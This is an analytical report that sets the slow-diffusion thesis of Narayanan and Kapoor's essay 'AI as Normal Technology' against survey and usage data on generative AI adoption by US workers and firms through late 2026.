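# "AI as Normal Technology": its claims about slow diffusion compared with AI adoption data

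## What the essay claims about the speed of diffusion, and what would test it

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 15 April 2025. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, two general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that most of the economy uses. Each took decades to change how people work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much and take about as long. They call AI "normal" because they disagree with people who expect it to become superintelligent, far beyond human ability, and to remake the economy within a few years.

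### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often conflate when discussing AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods that extend what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, and it can include changes to organisations, norms and laws.

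In software, for example, the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce prose and computer code, was an invention. The AI code editor, which puts such a model inside the program where developers write their code, was an innovation. Adoption occurs when a developer starts to use the editor. Diffusion occurs as other developers across the industry do the same and firms change whom they hire, how they check code and what they sell.

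Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stressed that diffusion has two parts. Individuals have to learn to use a product well, which tends to happen slowly but predictably. Organisations and laws may also have to change, which often takes collective action and is much harder to predict. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, call these stages early adoption and adaptation, and give a different kind of evidence for each.

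| Stage | Example from software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of models |
| Products and applications | AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software made to fit each person or team | Economic indicators |

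Under this scheme, a high benchmark score is no evidence of diffusion, and a survey that counts users measures only early adoption. Most of the economic effect should come with adaptation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) estimated that this stage would last decades. He added that it had not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI agents early. He could only speculate about what it would look like, suggesting for instance that companies might write their own software and need software firms less.

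### The speed limits

"AI as Normal Technology" calls anything outside the model that slows the path from capability to economic effect a "speed limit". Safety is the tightest limit in work where errors can seriously harm people. For an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques with a small set of hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is that testers find it harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave once it is in use. Regulators add their own requirements, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

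The essay's main example of such a failure is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, developed it. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly copying a diagnosis already made. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the tool reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* found that a random alert would have been about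 as good as the tool at ruling sepsis out.

This is good evidence that a model can pass its developer's tests and fail in hospitals, but weaker evidence that diffusion is slow. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that hundreds of US hospitals have put the updated version into use, and that health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients. The study tested the update on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at telling patients with sepsis from those without. Results still varied widely between institutions, and too many of the alerts were false. The researchers advised each hospital to run its own validation. If hospitals follow that advice, validation will slow diffusion in the way the essay describes,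 but the case shows that hospitals can skip this step.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, outside high-stakes work, diffusion is limited by how fast people and organisations change. They rely on the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories took up electricity. The gains became visible almost four decades after Edison opened his first central power station, and until then electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and belts and gears carried its power to the machines. Owners at first replaced the steam plant with an electric one and left the rest of the factory as it was, which gained them little. The large gains came when they laid out the whole factory around the production line, which they could do because electric power can go wherever a machine needs it. Workers then needed more autonomy and different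 training, and owners had to hire differently. Nobody could have planned all these changes in advance, and firms in many industries worked them out by experiment.

The history gives a reason to expect a long gap between a firm buying a technology and the purchase affecting its output, but whether AI will follow the same pattern is debatable. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, gives two replies that people who expect faster change might make. One is that AI may be flexible enough to adapt to existing work, whereas earlier technologies required firms to reorganise work around them. The other is that a few quick adopters, such as start-ups or countries with little regulation, could out-compete the cautious. The economy could then change quickly even if the typical established firm never learned to reorganise.

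The remaining limit is on how fast AI systems can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from that driving improved the technology. That loop took more than two decades because safety restricted how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is a poor substitute for the real thing. In ordinary offices, much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each firm. Slow adoption then slows innovation as well. *Lab vs. Life* notes the counter-argument that some skills, such as writing code,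 need much less feedback from the outside world. By that reasoning, software should be one of the first fields to move faster than the essay predicts, if any do.

### What kind of prediction this is

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a "median outcome", give the timescale as decades, and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median leaves room for faster outcomes, so a result somewhat ahead of schedule would not show that they were wrong. Without probabilities, nobody can score the prediction the way forecasters score theirs. More boldly, they claim that economic effects will be slow even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit, because the obstacles come after the methods are developed.

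Narayanan said in the 2026 keynote that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI. The 2025 guide had claimed that the thesis would survive self-improvement, although a footnote conceded that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In the keynote, Narayanan still did not expect self-improvement in a laboratory to put people out of work by itself.

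### Whether the thesis can be refuted

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also summarize their view on speed as "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment means making a capability available to users, whether or not they use it. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also dismiss a popular chart of ChatGPT's early growth, because two months is too short for people to change how they work. They accept that instant deployment removes one bottleneck and has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

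In the same guide, they reduced their thesis to the causal claim that a long chain of steps separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that people can act at many points along it. They called this a "very weak claim" and said many readers find it almost tautological.

That invites the objection that nothing could refute the essay's claim, because the same chain could explain slow diffusion by its length or fast diffusion by its speed. The *AI 2027* team, which wrote a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, has made a related complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor offer no concrete picture of 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a single model release should change anyone's opinion. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they told new sympathisers that a weak model was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough would be no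 reason to disagree.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are offering a causal framework to contrast with the superintelligence view, which holds that a sufficiently capable AI overcomes the barriers to its use. Detailed scenarios make sense to people who hold that view, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that human choices could lead to very different futures. Their reply is fair in that the two views do disagree about what follows a jump in capability. But it doesn't exempt their timescale from testing, because the claim that diffusion will take decades could be false. In the original essay, they said they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

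Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to the essay's claim about speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), on 10 November 2026. One of its four founding theses is that the speed of human and organisational change will hold back the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. The founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and list the pace of diffusion among the subjects on which the world needs evidence.

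### Five claims that data can test

The argument about speed yields five claims. Each could turn out to be false.

1. Intensity of use lags far behind the number of users. Intensity means how much people use a technology, for example the share of work hours in which they use it. The essay sets 40% of US adults against 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The claim would be in trouble if hours caught up with headcounts, so that the typical user relied on AI for much of the working day.

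2. Diffusion is not clearly faster than it was for earlier technologies once intensity counts. Narayanan and Kapoor put this cautiously: they think it "quite possible" that generative AI has spread more slowly than the personal computer did. Evidence against them would have to compare hours of use at the same age of each technology, and allow for the fact that a computer was expensive while a chatbot can be free. A lead in the number of users would not be enough.

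3. Organisations change slowly, so business use and productivity lag. Two findings together would tell against this: most firms using AI in their main operations within a few years, and a rise in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, that economists could trace to it. Purchases alone prove little, since factory owners bought electrical equipment long before it paid off.

4. High-stakes work is slowest. The contrary evidence would be hospitals, courts or transport companies handing serious decisions to modern AI about as quickly as offices adopt it for drafting. Such data must separate one task from another. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a count of doctors who use AI includes those who only have it transcribe their dictated notes.

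5. Better models do not by themselves bring fast economic effects. Output that jumped soon after a new model came out, in firms that had changed nothing else, would contradict this directly.

The last claim is hard to test because slow effects can have more than one cause. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan reported that models from three leading companies had become far more capable over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. A firm that holds back from AI agents may be slow to reorganise, or it may have judged correctly that the agents still fail too often. If unreliability is the main cause of delay, more reliable models could end it much sooner than the history of electrification would suggest.

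### Why three years can count against "decades" but cannot confirm it

ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass market at the end of November 2022, so 2023 to 2025 are the first three full years of data. These data would contradict the essay's prediction that the change will take decades if, by the end of 2025, AI already filled a large part of working time, and firms had reorganised around it and were producing measurably more per hour.

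Low adoption figures are much harder to interpret, because they are consistent with both fast and slow diffusion. Suppose people use AI in 2% of work hours. That share would reach 32% in four years if it doubled every year, and in 24 years if it doubled every six. The growth rate is more informative, but early growth is a poor guide to later growth. Growth can slow once everyone who is curious has tried a new product. It can also speed up late, as it did when factory owners finally redesigned their buildings. Three years after Edison's station opened, nobody could have told from the productivity figures whether the gains were ten years away or forty.

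## How fast people took up generative AI, and how much they use it

### ChatGPT's users since launch

ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users about two months after OpenAI launched it at the end of November 2022. Instagram and Netflix took years longer, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI has since mostly published figures for weekly users, a stricter count because it leaves out people who used ChatGPT during the month but not that week.

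The figures in the table come from two posts by Willison, a software developer who follows OpenAI (Willison, 2024; *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025), and from news reports by Newsio (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users*, 2025), CTV News, The Next Web (*OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026) and Radar Digital (*OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*).

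| Date | ChatGPT users | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly | Willison |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly | Willison |
| March 2025 | 500 million | Weekly | Newsio |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly | Newsio |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly | Willison |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly | CTV News |
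| July 2026 | Almost 1 billion | Weekly | The Next Web |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly | Radar Digital |

An OpenAI executive gave the same total of 1.2 billion on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The true number of people is probably lower because, as Radar Digital explains, OpenAI's researchers have counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts can be counted twice. It is also unclear when OpenAI began to include visitors who are not logged in, so some of the growth may come from a change in counting.

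In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the chart of ChatGPT's early growth compares it with the wrong products. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT and then disappointed. They argue that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once curious people had tried it, and that it "apparently" grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year.

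That last figure is imprecise. The doubling took 19 months if it is counted from the monthly figure for January 2023, but that compares monthly users with weekly users. On weekly figures alone, it took nine months. Growth slowed after the first rush but picked up again, and the number of weekly users grew 3.5-fold in the year to August 2025. Percentage growth has slowed since then, although OpenAI added about 500 million weekly users in the next 13 months. It reached a billion weekly users about seven months later than it had hoped.

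Much of the recent growth in users has come from outside the United States. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that India has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the US. In polls of US adults, the share who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9% between the summer and November of 2025. The overall growth in users is evidence against the suggestion that interest faded after the early adopters, but it doesn't address the more important objection in "AI as Normal Technology", that a person counted as a user may hardly use the product.

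Their most striking evidence for that objection, the figure of under 1% for daily use of "thinking" models, predates GPT-5, which could switch to such a model automatically. They say GPT-5 raised this use "dramatically", but give no new figure. In December 2025 Epoch AI still described regular users of reasoning modes as a small fraction. The rise after GPT-5 suggests that the earlier figure was low partly because the product was awkward, and that a redesign could raise it without people having to learn new habits first.

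### Hours of use at work

The essay's figures on intensity of use come from Bick, Blandin and Deming, three economists who added questions on generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) in August 2024. The survey goes out every quarter to about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. Respondents belong to an online panel and receive a small payment, so they are not a random sample. To correct for this, Bick, Blandin and colleagues recruit and weight respondents to match the population on age, education, income and other traits, then check the results against government surveys (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). The RPS agrees closely with those surveys on hours worked, earnings and working from home, although the researchers did not select people on any of these. People who join online panels could still be keener on AI than other people, but the RPS estimates of ChatGPT use are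 also close to those from a survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access.

Employed respondents say whether they use generative AI for their job. Those who do say how often they used it and for how long on a typical day, choosing from ranges such as one to four hours. These ranges give a lower and an upper bound on total hours. To measure time saved, the researchers ask people who used AI last week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Non-users count as zero in both measures.

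| Measure | Earliest figure | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work last week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted | 4.1% (around the end of 2024) | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.4% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 2.2% |

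The job-use figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the figures for weekly use and assisted hours come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts hours saved at 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 2.16% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026, though one flat quarter is little evidence about the trend.

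The essay used the same survey to estimate an effect on productivity. Its result implies that each assisted hour yields 25% more than it would without AI. For the two ends of its range of assisted hours, the sums are:

- 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125 percentage points
- 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875 percentage points

For every 1,000 hours worked, people would use AI for 5 to 35 hours and get an extra 1.25 to 8.75 hours' worth of work done.

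With 6.3% of work hours, the same assumption gives 1.6 percentage points, nearly twice the essay's upper figure. This gap doesn't measure growth since August 2024, because the essay gave a range, whereas Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* reports the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds. The midpoint of the essay's range is 2%, and the newer series starts at about 4% only a few months later. Most of that jump probably comes from a change in measurement, since real use is unlikely to have doubled while the share of workers using AI for their jobs fell slightly in late 2024. In the newer series, the share of hours rose by about half, from 4.1% to 6.3%.

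Workers also report a larger benefit than the essay assumed. They estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all work hours, or about 20 minutes for each hour they use it, a gain of roughly a third. But people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and the time they save may not become extra output.

Even so, the essay's claim that time spent using AI lags far behind the number of users has remained true through mid-2026. About 45% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, but it assists only about one in 16 of all work hours. Workers who used it in the past week did so for roughly one work hour in six on average. That share has risen only a little since 2024, so most of the extra hours have come from new users. Use also varies widely from worker to worker. In early 2025, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reported that, among workers who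 had used generative AI in the previous month, 32% spent an hour or more on it each workday and 47% spent between 15 minutes and an hour.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, published in August 2026, reports that about 55% of workers in a March 2026 household survey had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, most often to search for information. Of these, 24% had used it every day in the last week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. About 13% of all workers were therefore daily users and 38% weekly users. The weekly share is almost the same as in the RPS, although the Census Bureau used a broader definition of AI that included voice recognition. Among those who had used AI in the past week, a quarter said it had saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 10% said it had saved no time, and 3% said it had made their work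 take longer.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that AI use at work fell in the latest round of a survey by Hartley and colleagues but rose in the RPS and in Gallup's polls.

### "Widespread but shallow"

Since August 2025 the RPS has also measured which tasks people use AI for. The researchers show each worker the ten tasks that a US government database rates as most important in their occupation, then ask which of these they do and which AI regularly helps them with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in the four rounds to May 2026.

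Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of the study, reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% do more than half use it. Use is highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87%, and is only 5% among animal caretakers. The figures for single tasks are much lower. Under 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using AI, none has more than 70%, and nobody reported using AI to drive a truck.

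The variation in AI use within occupations matters most for the essay's argument. Even among people with the same job, tasks and access to chatbots, some use AI and others do not. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Better models alone may not close that gap, because the researchers' explanation is that people have to learn where AI helps. Those who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use it at home. Enthusiasts may start earlier and do more, which could explain some of this pattern. However, Bick and colleagues also find that external influences on whether people use AI at work predict their use outside work, which is harder to explain by enthusiasm.

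If learning is the main obstacle, today's beginners should make fuller use of generative AI as they gain experience. That fits the claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that individuals adapt slowly but predictably, though we can't infer from it whether this will take five years or twenty.

### Against the PC and the internet

The study cited in the essay found that 40% of US adults had taken up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the personal computer. The researchers have since revised the 40% figure, which is for August 2024, to 45%. Narayanan and Kapoor add caveats about price and hours of use, and describe how gradually people took up dial-up internet in the 1990s. People waited for PC prices to fall and often learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house before they paid for it at home. They can start using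 a chatbot on a device they already own.

Epoch AI makes the most careful case that generative AI spread at record speed. It looked at how long US households took to adopt earlier technologies and extended the trend to 2022. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households and the telephone about six, but later technologies spread faster. On this trend, a technology launched in 2022 should take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached 10% of the US population as weekly users in just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

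The comparison sets individuals who use ChatGPT against households that had older technologies, and Epoch estimated the US figures from ChatGPT's worldwide users and its web traffic. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between two years and eight. A bigger problem is that households had to buy most of the older technologies, and some needed wires to the house. ChatGPT required no such purchase or wiring, so its lead partly reflects how many people already had phones and computers.

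Epoch AI also compares older people's uptake of AI with their uptake of the internet. In late 2025, about 34% of US voters aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week. Roughly the same share of that age group was online in 2007, when the web was well over a decade old. This is good evidence that AI has reached reluctant users unusually fast, again helped by devices they already had.

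Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A reader objected that a chart of user numbers favours recent products because the world's population has grown. Alexander answered in the comments that the chart covers only about 20 years, too short for population growth to matter. He saw no chance that earlier technologies had spread faster, since the wheel took millennia to pass from one region to another. His answer did not address hours of use. Another commenter still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them to people who had been using e-mail for four decades.

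*AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, rejects the PC comparison and argues that AI is more like social media, search or the smartphone, which took off within years. Search and social media are a fairer comparison on price, but ChatGPT's growth is less exceptional next to theirs. The critique concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", but disputes that slow diffusion would make AI normal.

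It also complains that surveys miss the heaviest use, including use through an API, which lets other companies' software call a model. This is a fair criticism of the hours data. An employee can report an hour spent with a chatbot, but may not know about a model built into the firm's software. It is also unclear how many hours to count when an AI agent works unattended overnight.

Epoch AI's evidence on revenue and volume counts against the claims about slow diffusion in "AI as Normal Technology". OpenAI's revenue was running at $13 billion a year in August 2025 and growing more than fourfold annually, faster than its number of users. From late 2023 to late 2024, the company's volume of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, rose fiftyfold while ChatGPT's users roughly tripled. Epoch AI infers that volume per user may have grown by up to 20 times. Some of that growth could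 come from longer answers, which wouldn't necessarily mean that people rely on AI for more of their work. Volume through OpenAI's API has since kept growing, from the 6 billion tokens a minute that Willison recorded in October 2025 to the more than 15 billion that OpenAI reported in 2026.

Ordinary users' habits have changed less. ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in its app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March, according to Epoch AI. The share of users who pay fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025. It was back at about 5.5% in 2026, based on OpenAI's figures of over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users. The growth in volume therefore seems to come largely from businesses and a minority of heavy users.

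Generative AI has very probably gained users faster than the PC did. The essay's claim, however, was about how much people use the technology, and testing it would require figures for the hours people spent on PCs in the early 1980s. Neither Epoch nor the essay provides them, so the essay's wording, "quite possible", is fair, but there is little support for a stronger claim.

### Better models and hours of use

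If better models were enough to bring fast economic effects, use at work should have risen steeply since early 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

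At that rate the time horizon would have grown about eighteenfold between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same 15 months, the share of work hours that US workers said AI saved them grew by a third. Assisted hours grew by about half over a similar period. Use did not keep pace with capability over a year or so, and to that extent the essay was right.

The two growth rates are not directly comparable, though, because a share of hours cannot pass 100%, while a time horizon can keep doubling indefinitely. An eighteenfold rise from 4.1% would have meant AI assisting almost three quarters of all work hours in the United States. Counting hours also misses changes in how much people get done in each hour. A programmer who spends the same hour a day with a much better model may get far more done without changing the share of hours.

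The comparison also doesn't explain why use lags. METR's tasks are mostly software, while the RPS covers every kind of worker, including many whose jobs involve little that a model can do. A model that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable to trust. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For work of that kind, use may lag partly because the models aren't good enough.

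Use has grown much faster in at least one workplace, OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. These researchers build the technology, work in software and presumably don't pay for it themselves, so their use is weak evidence about the average office. But if the learning and cost barriers fall elsewhere, hours of use could follow capability much more closely than they have so far.

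## Use by businesses and in high-stakes work

### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The main source on AI use by US firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It covers nonfarm businesses of all sizes that have employees. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels that take turns, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. Most businesses do not reply. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by Allen (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board, reports about 20,000 responses per survey at the end of 2025.

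From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that this wording was not meant to cover simple tasks like drafting e-mails. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing, finance and human resources.

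The first two figures below come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The rest come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Every firm counts equally, whatever its size.

| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | Producing goods or services |
| Late 2025 | About 10% | Producing goods or services |
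| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | Any business function |
| 28 December 2025 | 17.7% | Any business function |
| 22 March 2026 | 19.1% | Any business function |
| 28 June 2026 | 21.7% | Any business function |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | Any business function |
| 18 October 2026 | 24.2% | Any business function, AI renamed "Super Intelligence" |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Any business function, AI renamed "Super Intelligence" |

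Most of the jump in November 2025 seems to come from the question's new wording rather than from growth in AI use. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, by Allen's calculation. At that pace, the share would have risen by less than one point by mid-November, but the published figure rose by about seven. Differences between industries also point to the wording. The rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, and factories are unlikely to have more than doubled their use of AI within weeks. Many of them probably already used it in the office but not on the production line.

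Joining the two series therefore gives the false impression that the share rose nearly sevenfold. It grew about 2.7-fold in two years under the old question, and by about 40% in the 11 months to early October 2026 under the new one.

The October 2026 name change followed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, quotes the new question, which gives the former term as "Artificial Intelligence or AI". The first two results under the new name are close to the last one under the old name, so the change seems to have confused few respondents.

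Growth has sped up during 2026. The share of firms using AI rose by about two percentage points between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, then by about five in the next five months. Use rose most among large firms. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data in which use by firms with at least 250 employees appeared to be falling. Willison's updated chart shows that use by these firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, under the new question. Use among firms with one to four employees was 23.3%.

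These figures still support the claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that businesses are adopting AI slowly. Almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, about one firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services, and a year later only a quarter used it for any purpose. If that share kept rising by roughly eight percentage points a year, its average pace since November 2025, it would reach half by late 2029.

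### Why published rates range from 18% to 78%

Other surveys from the same months give much higher figures. One is the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives every month. The 32% in the table comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), and the other figures come from Allen.

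| Survey, around the end of 2025 | Who answers | What counts as use | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | A respondent for the firm | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Firms | 18% |
| BTOS, employment-weighted | A respondent for the firm | The same | Workers, by employer | 32% |
| RPS | Workers | Generative AI for their own job | Workers | 41% |
| SBU, employment-weighted | Senior executives | Any of seven kinds of technology, including robotics and language models | Workers, by employer | 78% |

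A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of average can change the result. Suppose a town has ten firms with 500 workers in total. Nine firms have 10 workers each, and the tenth has 410. The large firm and one small firm use AI, and half the staff at each use it.

- Firm-weighted: 2 of 10 firms use AI, or 20%.
- Employment-weighted: 420 of 500 workers have an employer that uses AI, or 84%.
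- Workers: 210 of 500 use AI themselves, or 42%.

All three figures are correct, and employment in the real economy is nearly as concentrated in large firms as it is in the town. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers.

Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. A figure published a month after Allen's note suggests that these differences explain less of the gap between the two business surveys than Allen thinks. Weighting the BTOS by employment raises its rate of AI use by 14 percentage points to 32%, which is still 46 points below the SBU's. The SBU's larger firms cannot account for the rest of the gap either. When every firm in the SBU counts equally, 69% use AI, more than double the rate the BTOS found in early 2026 among firms with at least 250 employees.

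Differences in the questions and respondents must explain most of the remaining gap. The SBU's list includes older technologies, such as machine learning for processing data, that a BTOS respondent might not think of as AI. Counting only language models lowers the SBU rate to 54%. About a tenth of BTOS respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, while executives may know more about it or feel pressure to report it. A "yes" from an executive can also mean very little use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

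The BTOS almost certainly misses some AI use. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, at least 41% must work somewhere that AI is in use, yet the employment-weighted BTOS figure is only 32%. The two surveys cover slightly different groups, since the BTOS leaves out farms and self-employed people without staff. But the Census researchers found the same discrepancy within their own survey. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* attributes this partly to workers who start using AI before their firm formally adopts it.

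The lower figures are more relevant to the essay's argument about organisations, because a worker can adopt AI by opening a chatbot without the firm changing anything.

### What firms use AI for

Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Census Bureau added questions about how firms use AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded. Bonney and colleagues found that use was narrow even among adopters, 57% of which used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, which fits the low figures under the old question.

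Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About two thirds of firms used it for three tasks or fewer. Two thirds said that AI only helped workers with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

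AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. In information, finance and professional services, between 50% and 60% of very large firms used AI. In retail, about 14% of all firms did in spring 2026, according to the Census Bureau. More than half of firms in some parts of the economy therefore already use AI, a share that firms overall may not reach for years. Most work in those parts consists of text, data and code, so the models suit them best.

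There is much less evidence that firms have reorganised their work around AI. The Census Bureau asked firms that use AI whether they had trained staff, altered workflows or bought new technology in the last six months to make use of it. In North Carolina, most had made no such change, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The few that had made changes had most often developed new workflows or trained current staff. Nationally, Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms said AI had not affected their total employment in the last six months, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% reported no effect.

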